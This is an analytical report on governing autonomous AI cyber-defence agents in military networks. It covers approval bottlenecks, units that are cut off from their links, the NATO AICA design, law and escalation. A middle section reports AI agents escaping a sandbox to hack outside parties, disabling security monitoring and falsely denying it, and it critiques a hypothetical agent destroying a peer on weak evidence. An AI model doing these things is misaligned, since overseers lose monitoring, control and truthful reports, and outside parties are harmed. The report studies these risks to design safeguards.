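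Test evidence can take a long time to gather. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of an agent's isolations hit healthy machines, a board would need about 300 supervised isolations in a row without a mistake. At ten a day, that takes a month. The result would apply only to similar conditions, so a flawless record in garrison would not show how the agent behaves when the headquarters moves.

The published results would not justify giving an agent much authority. On the Swedish range, even the better of the two learned defenders disrupted the network far more than people did. A board that followed Lohn and colleagues' approach might let such an agent recommend isolations but not carry them out.

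Nichols (2026) would also make agents earn their authority, but would let them do more with it. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* proposes placing agents under military commanders who give them a mission, state their intent and own all the risk. The agents would sometimes have to act when they could not reach their commander. Nichols would qualify them task by task, because general ability is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular task. In results published by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

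This unevenness is a problem for Task Force Lexington's comparison of agents with human recruits. Eubank says the command trains agents "to the same standard" as people. An examiner can assume that a soldier who passes a hard test will manage the easy parts of the job. An agent that passes may still fail at them, so it needs to be tested on a wider range of tasks than a person would for the same role.

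Nichols's experience is weaker support for letting agents act freely. It comes from a hobby, running agents in a basement to find underpriced computer hardware, where a mistake means a bad purchase. The proposal that commanders own the risk settles who is accountable for an error, which is important, but it does not make the error less likely.

### Approval and undo under pressure

Asking a person helps only if the person has time to think. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to judge each request and so can handle 12 an hour. During an attack, the agent sends 60 an hour. After an hour, 48 requests are waiting, and the next to arrive would wait four hours. The officer can either let the queue grow, which delays the agent's response by hours, or approve requests without reading them.

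If the person approves every request, the approval step is worse than none, even though a human is formally in the loop. The unit isolates just as many healthy machines as it would if the agent acted alone, and it isolates the compromised ones later. In the barracks example, the expected loss is 20 + 40d with this approval step and 20 with an agent that does not ask.

Several specialists interviewed by Lohn and colleagues warned that cyber operations might outpace human capacity. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a paper on protecting power grids, makes the broader point that existing rules for cybersecurity and AI assume humans are central to decisions, which is no longer true of defence at machine speed. But people are not always too slow. Lohn and colleagues note that large files take time to copy, and that automated attackers may deliberately go slowly to avoid detection. People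 can therefore still make some decisions properly, provided that trivial requests do not crowd them out. Giving the agent authority over office computers would help by reducing the number of requests it sends the officer.

Checking the agents' work afterwards has the same difficulty. Eubank told the October conference that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If checking that work took a tenth as long as the officer needed to do it, two days of output would keep one person busy for about two and a half working weeks. Supervisors will therefore have to check samples. They can also test themselves by having a few plainly wrong proposals added to the queue, since approving one would show that an officer was no longer supervising properly.

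Whether an agent's action can be fully undone depends on when the agent takes it, as well as on the action itself. Suppose that at 14:00 the agent mistakenly isolates the server that passes orders to the guns, and a person reconnects it at 14:06. If an order to cease fire went out at 14:03, it arrives three minutes late, and the guns keep firing in the meantime. Reconnecting the server doesn't undo the harm done in those three minutes. On a quiet night, the same six-minute outage might not matter at all.

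Some technical steps are hard to reverse too. Removing a temporary firewall block takes seconds. Patching, also one of Griffin's seven functions, may require a restart, and a patch that breaks an old application may take longer to remove than to install.

Undoing an action can also go wrong. If the attack was real, reconnecting the machine lets the intruder back in. If the alarm was false, the evidence that triggered it may still be there, so the agent may isolate the machine again a moment later. The undo function should stop the agent from repeating the action on the same evidence, and whoever uses it should record why.

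### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Besides misjudging evidence, an agent may go beyond its instructions, and AI companies disclosed cases of this in 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI models were supposed to complete an evaluation inside a sandbox. Instead, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws and broke into the systems of outside parties, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Just Security, the models were pursuing a narrow task, and OpenAI had taken steps to contain them.

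Two smaller incidents are closer to what a defensive agent does. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team during a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent removed a program's connection to a monitoring system to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

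A defensive agent would receive many instructions that could be read the same way. An officer might tell it to cut down on false alarms, free up bandwidth or get the map server running again as fast as possible, and switching off some monitoring would help with all of these. It would also start with powers that OpenAI's models had to break in to get. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, as calling it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to "neutralize threats". The article reports his remark in connection with Army Cyber Command's plans for offensive agents, but a defensive agent has much the same mandate inside its own network.

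The false denial matters for Griffin because the Army wants the system to create and update the service tickets that form its audit trail. An agent that misreports its actions in those tickets will leave a clean record. Auditors should compare the tickets with the logs of the security tools that carried out the commands, and the agent should not have permission to edit those logs. Monitoring, logging and the kill switch all need to run on systems that the agent cannot change.

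Sok called the Hugging Face break-in a "reality check" and pointed out that it was unintended, whereas an enemy would do such damage on purpose. Eubank has responded to concerns about the command's own agents by saying that none of them "have strayed to this point", and credits a "tight framework" for this. At the August conference, Eubank also said that because the command trains every agent in a work role, "there’s no rogue things going on here".

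The second argument is weak, since OpenAI's agents also had narrow jobs and caused trouble through what they were able to do while carrying them out. The tight framework is a better argument, because an agent without permission to disable monitoring has to get around that limit first. The command's agents may also differ from OpenAI's. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the task force had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. A less capable model would probably find it harder to break out of a sandbox, but it might misread an instruction just as easily.

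Eubank's statement covers about six months, when humans closely supervised the agents. It would be stronger evidence if the command published how many actions the agents took and how it checked for violations. The statement is also little evidence of how the agents will behave with fewer guardrails, so the count of trouble-free actions should restart from zero each time the board widens an agent's authority.

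## Defending units that are cut off or jammed

Adjustable thresholds, an undo function and a kill switch work only while a supervisor's commands can reach the agent. In a contested environment, an enemy jams, hacks or destroys the links and machines a force depends on, so those commands may not arrive for hours.

A vehicle, ship or forward headquarters may lose its links without warning, or switch off its radios so that the enemy cannot locate it. Even a working link may carry very little data. Over a 16-kilobit-per-second radio channel, a 200-byte alert takes a tenth of a second, 100 megabytes of logs take nearly 14 hours, and a 7-gigabyte language model takes 40 days. Remote analysts may therefore receive an alert without the supporting logs, and a large update to the agent has to wait until somebody can deliver it by hand.

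The computers on board are often small. Kott and colleagues list limited memory and processing power, heat, air pressure and G-forces among the conditions an agent must tolerate. The crew usually includes no security staff, and the enemy may capture the equipment. Axios reports that an early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Vendors changed it so that soldiers log in once and further security controls run in the background. This suits the crew, but if those controls fail, anyone who captures a signed-in tablet gets its owner's access.

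### More autonomy or less

The case for autonomy is strongest when a unit is cut off or jammed, because it may be unable to reach anyone for a decision. Kott (2023) writes in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* that sophisticated malware may begin by cutting or falsifying the link to the remote monitoring centre, so a unit can lose its remote defenders without any jamming. If the link is falsified, the vehicle may still look healthy to the centre. An attacker who takes control of a moving vehicle also has to be stopped within seconds. Kott therefore wants a local agent even if it is less capable than the remote centre.

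The lost connection that makes the agent necessary also prevents anyone outside from correcting it, updating it or switching it off. Kott thinks live intervention would usually do more harm than good anyway, and compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car to avoid a pedestrian. People would instead shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training data and tests, and adjust its goals and limits while it runs. Those adjustments also need a connection, so people can shape a cut-off unit's agent only beforehand.

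In the Swedish range test, people disrupted the network far less than the automated defenders did, which counts against Kott's view of human intervention. However, those people were used to analysing logs, so the result applies more to a headquarters with its own cyber team than to a tank crew.

Designers also have to decide whether losing contact should change the agent's authority. Giving it more authority lets an enemy jam the link and then plant evidence for the agent to act on, while taking authority away lets the enemy disable the defence by jamming alone. It is safer to leave the agent's authority unchanged and have a named person on site answer the questions it would have put to remote experts. A crewless vehicle's orders must instead give a default answer to each question. A crew should have a physical switch that stops the agent.

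### NATO's design, part by part

The Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) reference architecture is a general plan of the parts such an agent needs and how they connect. Kott and colleagues design the agent to fight malware that is already inside a system, but allow it to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it runs and only within set rules of engagement. A shared plan would make agents bought by different NATO countries more likely to work together.

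| Part | What it does | Difficulty for a cut-off unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects and cleans data about the agent, its machine and network traffic | Malware may notice the agent reading data |
| World model | Stores what is normal, what has happened and how the system reacts to changes | Information about new threats stops arriving |
| Planning | Predicts where possible actions lead and selects a plan | Looking far ahead takes a lot of computing |
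| Action | Carries out the plan with administrator rights, checks the effects and adjusts | A mistake may disable the only working radio |
| Learning | Updates the agent's knowledge from results | Nobody reviews what it has learned |
| Collaboration | Finds and authenticates other agents, shares data and agrees on joint plans | Transmissions may reveal the unit, and the enemy may control another agent |
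| Stealth | Hides the agent from malware | Supervisors may lose sight of it too |

The planner uses one function to list the feasible actions in a situation and another to predict the situations each action could lead to. In one of Kott and colleagues' examples, a vehicle is in combat when the agent finds an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. The agent can do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer system. The planner predicts that shutting down the radio may leave a weapon malfunctioning.

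Repeating the two functions produces a tree of possible futures. With 20 actions and three possible outcomes for each, the tree has 60 branches after one step and nearly 13 million after four. Kott and colleagues expect to prune the tree, and in an emergency the agent would take one of the first plans it found. That saves time, but the agent would then consider the fewest plans in combat, when a mistake may do the most harm.

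They think it is possible to establish a baseline of normal behaviour because most army systems have precisely defined operating limits. This is more plausible for a vehicle's controls than for a headquarters running 40 applications. When the vehicle is parked, the agent could also experiment, for instance by closing a network port to see what stops working, though they consider this unsuitable for most military situations.

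Kott and colleagues describe three settings for an agent's learning: it can learn nothing during a mission, only gather information to learn from later, or learn in ways that change its behaviour immediately. The second looks best for a cut-off unit, where nobody can inspect the data before the agent learns from it. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from data that nobody has tampered with. After a long spell of jamming, for example, it might learn that asking headquarters is pointless and stop trying, which Kott and colleagues want to prevent.

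One of their scenarios puts the agent outside the operating system it protects, where malware should be unable to see or deceive it. They also recommend that an agent trying to stay hidden collect data only on demand, but concede that this may cut the agent off from outside orders.

The 2019 version of the design left several parts for later, including three that a cut-off unit would need: the negotiation protocol, the way agents raise alarms and the monitoring of the agent's own security.

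Theron and colleagues had planned a basic prototype by 2019. In 2021 an international working group built one, AICAproto21, from open-source components in containers, which are self-contained software packages. According to Kott, it could take defensive action once it received an indication of an attack. The group concentrated on the framework connecting the parts and left knowledge representation and automated reasoning, on which the world model and planner depend, for future work. The developers warned that running several containers at once could burden low-power machines such as drones. Blakely and colleagues then evaluated a prototype AICA at NATO's 2022 exercise.

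Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, did not expect such agents to be in daily military use for at least 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 at the earliest. A language model could now supply some of the missing reasoning if the vehicle has enough power and cooling to run one. Britain's research programme aimed for "Full Auto" defence of military platforms but had achieved something more modest by its final year, when Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) described several of the programme's concepts as ready to support human defenders.

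### When nobody answers

When a decision needs input from headquarters, Kott and colleagues have the agent send a question and wait. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the command, answers, acts and reports the result. If no reply arrives, the agent decides for itself.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical 28-second fight. An agent called Blue-17 suspects malware and asks its command node what to do. After about three seconds without an answer, it asks two neighbouring agents, and at ten seconds it stops waiting. Still unsure, it diverts the suspected malware and its traffic into a decoy, where it can watch them. At 23 seconds a late reply arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has compromised Blue-23, quarantines it and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

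In the first half, the agent asks, waits for a fixed time and then takes a fairly mild step that preserves evidence, which is a good model for a cut-off agent. The second half is dangerous. Blue-17 takes a destructive action on another agent's machine, which the design's own assumptions forbid, and it does so on weak evidence. An invalid signature shows only that the message is not a valid one from Blue-23. Interference may have damaged the message, or an enemy may have forged it, since producing an invalid signature requires no secret key. An enemy who could get such messages onto the network might trick healthy agents into destroying one another.

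Blue-17 should discard the message, temporarily stop relying on Blue-23 and ask it to prove its identity again. Kott and colleagues also suggest that a certain number of machines might have to agree before an agent may copy itself to a new machine.

### Agents that see only their own part

Several agents can work under a master agent or as equals. A master makes coordination easier, but if it fails or loses contact, its simplest clients may only be able to send data and wait for commands. Equals can keep defending their own parts of the network, though reaching agreement is harder. Xu (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)*, a book Kott edited, favours giving each agent several functions but not all of them. Capturing an agent with every function would expose the whole design, while agents with one function each would struggle to team up even for simple missions.

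Kott and colleagues propose that agents exchange only what a joint task requires, so that a captured agent reveals less. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) reports that agents exchanging single-bit messages outperformed agents that needed information about the whole network. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two agents each guard one part of a simulated network with six machines. They learn which agent should send information to which, and they send it only through authorised channels.

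A one-bit message suits a weak radio link, but agents that learn to communicate this way learn its meaning by training together. An ally's agent, trained separately, would not understand it, and neither would a supervisor reading the log. A coalition network needs at least some messages with an agreed meaning, such as "I have isolated this server until 14:30".

Without such messages, two agents can work against each other even when each responds sensibly to what it sees. Suppose one starts restoring the planning server from a backup machine. The agent guarding the backup machine sees a large, unexpected transfer and blocks it, leaving the planning server half restored and unusable.

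One remedy is to make a single agent responsible for each machine and require other agents to reserve the machine before using it. Reservations should expire so that an agent that loses contact does not hold a machine indefinitely. The same problem can arise between a local agent and the remote centre, so Kott calls for a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth.

In the NATO design, an agent asked to shut down a service may agree, finish its current work first, ask for something in return or ignore the request. This bargaining may take too long during a fast attack. Cambridge Consultants' *Pioneering AI cyberattack response for the UK military* describes a simpler arrangement for vehicles, which the company has tried in simulation. Each agent judges whether its action suits the situation, since stopping the vehicle, for example, might be right on an empty road but dangerous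 in the middle of a junction. The agents then choose a response together.

A captured agent is a harder problem because it may hold valid keys, which would let it sign false messages. It can raise false alarms, stay silent about real attacks or, if the agents learn from one another, teach the others something that makes them vulnerable. Kott and colleagues propose using a security chip to check each agent's software, but they note that such chips check it only at start-up and so miss a later takeover.

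Xu recommends Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods for reaching agreement even if some participants lie. When messages may be delayed unpredictably, a group that has to withstand *f* dishonest members needs at least

**n = 3f + 1**

members. A vehicle with three agents therefore cannot guarantee agreement if the enemy controls one of them. With four it can, but three of the four must be in contact, so jamming two of them stops the vote. Voting is best kept for slow and serious steps, such as expelling an agent, while each agent goes on protecting its own machine without a vote. Xu calls the problem of testing agent teams that may be unable to reach their headquarters, some of them perhaps compromised, "little understood".

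### Six hours without a link

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters with no security staff of its own is in the middle of an operation when it loses contact with its remote cyber team from 02:00 to 08:00. It can still reach its own units by voice radio. At 02:20 its AI defence agent detects the planning software contacting an unfamiliar machine and estimates a 57% chance that an intruder controls the software.

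With the earlier illustrative values for a planning server during an operation (L = 100, r = 0.8, C = 60), isolation is worthwhile only at probabilities above 75%, so the agent should leave the software running. The remote team cannot investigate for almost six hours.

The defending AI can still ask the duty officer, who cannot tell whether the alert is real but knows whether the staff can manage without the planning software. If the staff first copy the current plan onto paper, losing the software will do less harm. Suppose this reduces C from 60 to 35, including the harm from working more slowly. The threshold falls to 35 ÷ 80 = 44%, and isolation becomes the better choice.

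| Choice at 57% | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leave the planning software running | 57 |
| Isolate it without warning | 71 |
| Switch to paper, then isolate it | 46 |

Even if the changeover took long enough to reduce r to 0.7, the loss would be only 52. Being able to work by hand is therefore part of the unit's cyber defence, because it lets the unit isolate a suspect system on weaker evidence.

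The commander should settle the agent's orders before the link fails. They might look like this:

| Action | Order |
|---|---|
| Save the logs and a copy of the server's memory | Do it at once |
| Put a warning on every plan the software produces | Do it at once |
| Block the connection to the unfamiliar machine | Do it at once and tell the duty officer |
| Isolate the planning software | Wait until the duty officer confirms that the staff have switched to paper |
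| Isolate the data layer, the radios or the link to the guns | Leave alone unless the responsible officer orders it |
| Delete or reinstall the planning software | Leave it for the cyber team |
| Act on another unit's machines, or change its own rights | Never |

Deleting the software could destroy both the evidence and the only complete copy of the plan. The orders should also name the duty officer's deputy, because the agent may need an answer while the officer is asleep or unreachable.

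The staff mark the last known positions on a paper map and write the time beside each one. They check the positions by voice, since an intruder may have altered the data before the alert. Units authenticate themselves with codes issued in advance, and one person logs every report and order. This is slow. If 30 units each need a minute on the same channel, a full round of reports takes half an hour, so some positions on the map will always be about that old.

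The connection failures in the NGC2 trial show that units need such a fallback even without a reported attack. But the soldiers who used whiteboard maps had not lost access and, according to Axios, kept the boards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The trial does not show whether whiteboards helped the soldiers who lost access, or how well a headquarters would manage on paper for six hours. A unit can test this by running part of an exercise with the platform switched off.

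### Reconnection

When the link returns at 08:00, the headquarters should not immediately merge its data with everyone else's, because false plans or positions could spread through the shared data layer. The cyber team first has to establish whether it can trust the agent. The team can check the agent's software and compare the agent's account of the night with the security tools' logs.

Kott and colleagues propose that agents store compressed records while cut off and upload them when power and bandwidth allow. The order of the uploads matters on a slow link. The record of actions can go first, since 200 actions at 500 bytes each take 50 seconds to send over the 16-kilobit channel. The full logs can follow over a better link, or somebody can carry them to the cyber team on a disk.

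Commands that arrive late are another hazard. Suppose the remote team sends a command at 02:25 to restart the planning server, but the network doesn't deliver it until 08:01. The restart would erase evidence in the server's memory that investigators may still want. Every command to the agent should therefore carry an expiry time, and so should any order to troops that would be harmful if it arrived late.

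The staff then have to reconcile the paper log with the shared map. The log might put a company at a bridge at 05:40, while a report from 03:15 that places it in a village doesn't reach the map until 08:02. Software that keeps the latest arrival would then move the company back to the village. It should compare the times of observation instead, and keep both entries so that an officer can settle any contradiction that affects current orders. The staff should keep plans from the suspect software separate until investigators know when the trouble began, which may have been well before 02:20.

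## Effects outside the defended network: law, escalation and nuclear command

The orders for the cut-off headquarters allowed its agent to block a connection to an unfamiliar machine, but not to do anything to the machine itself. Blocking the connection is an internal response, which acts only on the defender's own machines, accounts and traffic. Breaking into the machine to find out who controlled it would have been an external response, which acts on other people's machines, accounts or traffic, possibly in another country.

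| Response | Type | Who else may be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine, revoke an account, block traffic at the boundary | Internal | Outsiders who depend on the service |
| Trap the intruder in a decoy | Internal | Normally nobody |
| Plant a file that reports its location when a thief opens it | Mostly external, because the file runs on the thief's machine | Anyone to whom the thief passes the file |
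| Break into the attacker's relay to trace the attack | External | The relay's owner, who may be another victim |
| Disable the attacker's server | External | Everyone who uses that server |
| Strike back at other enemy systems | External | Possibly many civilians |

### Where the boundary blurs

In a shared cloud, one physical server may run programs for several customers. An agent that shuts down the Army's own virtual machine affects only the Army, but one with permission to shut down the physical server might also take a hospital's booking system offline.

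An AI agent defending an allied network may need the ally's consent to act there. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction on testing offensive cyber tools, defines "blue space" as the parts of cyberspace that the United States and its partners protect, plus any others that the department may be ordered to protect. Blue space can therefore include a server that an ally owns. An agreement with the ally might let an agent block traffic to that server but not restore it from a backup.

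A response confined to the armed forces' own system can still harm civilian suppliers. For example, if an agent revokes the account that a shipping company uses to receive military orders, containers may be left on a quay.

An agent cannot reliably tell from network traffic who owns a machine or whether the owner has consented. Its operators therefore have to list the machines it may send commands to, and separate software has to enforce the list.

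### The law on external responses

A state does not have to justify isolating its own computer to other states, but it may have to justify interfering with a computer abroad. Governments agree that sovereignty, a state's authority over its territory, covers the computers there, but they disagree about how much interference violates it. France said in 2019 that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. Britain holds that an existing rule bans coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and that sovereignty adds no separate ban on cyber operations.

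A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise be illegal but is lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state may act only against the state responsible for the original wrong, and only to make it stop or make amends, not to punish it. The harm must be in proportion to the injury, the effects should be reversible where possible, and the response must not involve force. The injured state must normally call on the other to stop and give notice of its plans, although it can skip the notice if the matter is urgent.

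According to the Commission's commentary, a state that misjudges the situation acts at its own risk. Attackers often work through hacked computers in other countries. If an agent disables one of these computers after misidentifying it as the enemy's, the agent's own government may have broken the law, and the software's error would not excuse it.

A government that does not know who is attacking might instead plead necessity, which can excuse harm to a state that did nothing wrong. But the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. The plea fails if isolating one of the defender's own machines would have stopped the attack.

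The right to use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves this term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, whereas the United States holds that any illegal use of force qualifies. Copying a commander's plans would not normally qualify, but it is less clear whether wiping a map server without injuring anyone would. Even after an armed attack, the defender may use only necessary and proportionate force to end it.

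Once an armed conflict has begun, the main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts duties of proportionality and precaution. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means that attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. The protocol counts violence "in offence or in defence" as an attack, so these duties apply to a defensive agent too. Governments still disagree about whether disabling a computer without physical damage is an attack in this sense.

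| Judgement | Where the law requires it | What an agent has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Countermeasures, self-defence | Addresses and tools, which others can copy or borrow |
| How grave is the attack? | Self-defence | Damage to its own network, but seldom the human consequences |
| Would an internal response be enough? | Necessity, self-defence | A good deal, since it knows its own options |
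| Who else uses the target? | Proportionality and precautions in armed conflict | Very little without breaking in |
| What is the military advantage? | Proportionality in armed conflict | Only what operations staff supply |

An agent is best placed to make the third judgement, and will often find that no external response is needed. For the other judgements, it can collect evidence and prepare options for a commander and a legal adviser. In wartime they could approve a particular enemy server as a target in advance, but the approval should expire soon because the server may change hands or acquire civilian users.

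### The scope of Directive 3000.09

The best-known US policy on autonomous weapons does not necessarily cover such an agent. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still reported that exclusion in March.

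On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. Developers should therefore check the latest text before relying on the 2023 exclusion. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains the order and argues that the whole software chain leading to a strike should be treated as a weapon system.

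Removing the exclusion would probably change little for internal defence, because the 2023 directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. It would matter more for an agent that disables enemy servers, since the directive covers non-lethal and non-physical force. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive exempts some non-lethal weapons used against equipment from this requirement, so the agent might not need their approval.

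The Department of War instruction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, sets separate testing rules for offensive cyber tools. It covers code, including AI, whose decision logic causes an attack effect. Testers must consider collateral damage, misuse and "co-optability", or how easily someone else could take over the tool. Before settling the test plan, they must also assess how the tool might interact with critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems.

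In an emergency, the instruction lets senior commanders waive some but not all of the tests, and the department must complete the skipped ones later. It also excludes unmodified, publicly available software, so an off-the-shelf AI agent might be exempt from testing, though a script directing it to attack something probably would not be. The instruction governs only testing. Permission to use a tool comes from a commander's legal authority and orders, so passing every test does not entitle an agent to act.

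### Offensive agents and defensive intent

Army Cyber Command's plans for offensive agents centre on a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, according to documents that Biddle reported on in October 2026. One document, sent to potential contractors, describes agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The programme is at an early stage, so the documents show what the command wants rather than what its agents can do.

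Defensive and offensive agents need many of the same skills, such as mapping a network, working out which account controls a server and shutting down systems. A foreign government that finds an American agent on one of its servers cannot see the agent's orders, so it may not believe that the agent was only tracing an intrusion.

A defensive agent could in principle be distinguished from an offensive one, because it needs passwords for its own side's machines but no tools for breaking into anyone else's. Inspectors could check this, but few armed forces would let a rival examine the software that protects their headquarters. It is easier to confine automatic responses to the defended network, where a rival's staff are less likely to encounter the agent and have to guess its purpose.

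### How a defensive act could escalate

A rival might misread a defensive act as preparation for war. Suppose countries A and B are in a crisis:

1. A's agent finds B's intruder in its command network and disables the server in B that controls the intrusion.
2. B loses the server and its view of A's plans, which it had been using to check that A was not about to attack.
3. B's staff expect a real attack to begin by blinding them, and conclude that one may have started.
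4. B disperses its missiles so that they will survive.
5. A sees the missiles moving and prepares to strike first.

If each step after the first had a 10% chance of following from the one before, a single action by the agent would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to step 5. But agents can act very often, and a thousand such actions, if independent, would raise the chance of reaching step 5 at least once to about 10%.

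An internal response is safer but still carries some risk. If A isolates the compromised server instead, B still loses its view of A's plans and may notice A's units switching to backup radios. But B's own equipment keeps working, so the event looks less like the start of an attack.

Escalation could also come from two automated systems reacting to each other. Suppose each side's agent disables *g* of the other side's machines for every machine it loses. Starting from one lost machine, the *n*th response disables

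**gⁿ machines**

If g = 2 and each response takes five seconds, the twelfth response comes after a minute and disables 4,096 machines. An officer who needs 15 minutes to approve a response would still be considering the first. If g = 0.5, the exchange soon dies out. If both agents act only inside their own networks, g is zero and this kind of exchange cannot start.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the proposed routes to escalation, but notes that such arguments usually rest on strongly pessimistic assumptions about uncertainty. Uncertainty can also make people cautious. In tabletop games about cyber crises, described in a report carried by the Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they doubted that a government was behind the attack. An AI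 agent that struck back without establishing whether a government was responsible would remove this restraint.

### What the war games show

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS held on 21 July 2026 to test how an AI attacker might choose its targets. A bipartisan group that included members of two House committees played the US government. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. It had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces in effect quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the American transport networks needed to send troops.

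Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and railways, and five involved information or AI, such as sensor manipulation and prompt injection. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first of three moves, Red Kraken focused on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. In the second, it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that link shippers to the government. In the third, it targeted AI-enabled logistics software that the American players had left undefended, attacking training data, model inputs and the steps at which people approve decisions.

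The rules partly explain this success, because Red Kraken could respond to the Americans' choices. If a defender spread 30 tokens evenly over ten targets, an attacker with 30 tokens who saw this could put six on each of five targets and win all five. The exercise shows that a trained agent can find gaps in a defence, but not how often a real attack would succeed. People made the American choices, so it did not test automated defence. CSIS leaves escalation risk to later games.

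An AI player may also behave differently from the government it imitates. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI adversary. Its definition of such an adversary includes a model of the state's escalation thresholds, which somebody has to choose. League and Dawson (2026) used AI players for two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. In their article, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they say they do not know the answer.

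Another war game dealt directly with an automated defence. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for Vox, Keating (2026) describes playing a Chinese general in a game that Stanford University's Hoover Institution held in autumn 2025. China specialists and staffers from both major US parties played the other senior roles. In the scenario, set in May 2026, China and the United States came to the brink of all-out war over Taiwan. Keating writes that it illustrates how an AI-enabled defensive system could cause a crisis to spin out of control.

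That story came from the game's script, so it is not evidence that such a system would start a crisis. At most, the game could show how people react after such a system starts one. Keating also agreed not to name or quote the other players, so readers cannot easily compare their reasoning with his. That autumn, on 7 October, the Hoover Institution held a public panel on AI in US–China crises, which considered whether AI might stabilise them as well as make them worse.

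### Whether strong defence calms a crisis

A leader who expects to lose command of the armed forces has a reason to use them first. A defence that keeps command working removes some of that pressure.

Suppose a leader believes that waiting carries a 40% chance of war. In illustrative units, war after waiting would cost 100 if command survived and 300 if it failed, while striking first would cost 60. If q is the chance that command would fail, the expected cost of waiting is

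**0.4 × (100 + 200q)**

Waiting is better only if q is below 25%.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defence, q = 50% | 80 | 60 |
| Strong defence, q = 10% | 48 | 60 |
| Strong defence that also makes striking first safer | 48 | 40 |

The case for strong defence is that it protects command while a leader waits (second row), but the main objection is that it also protects command from retaliation if that leader strikes first (third row). Whether defence calms a crisis depends on which effect is larger.

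*Hacking Nuclear Stability* offers some experimental evidence from a series of games with 115 groups. Each group had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both or neither. The greater danger was overconfidence in the hacking tool, which encouraged more aggressive plans to attack the enemy's forces. Weaknesses in a group's own system were a secondary danger because they encouraged players to delegate authority in advance or automate it.

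Better defence should reduce the second danger directly. It reduces the first only if the enemy learns that its hacking tools may not work, so a state that wants this benefit has to reveal something about its defences. The evidence comes from players in an imagined crisis, though, and real leaders might be more cautious.

### Nuclear command as the limiting case

The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to receive warnings and direct nuclear forces. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Many conventional networks and sensors also feed into these systems, or could.

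Public discussion of AI in nuclear command concerns warning and decision support more than automatic cyber defence. In September 2025, Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. The most defensible use for cyber defence would be a detector that alerts people to a possible intrusion but cannot isolate anything. Isolating a link that carries attack warnings could easily do more harm than it prevents, and in that case the isolation rule would keep the link connected however strong the evidence of an intrusion.

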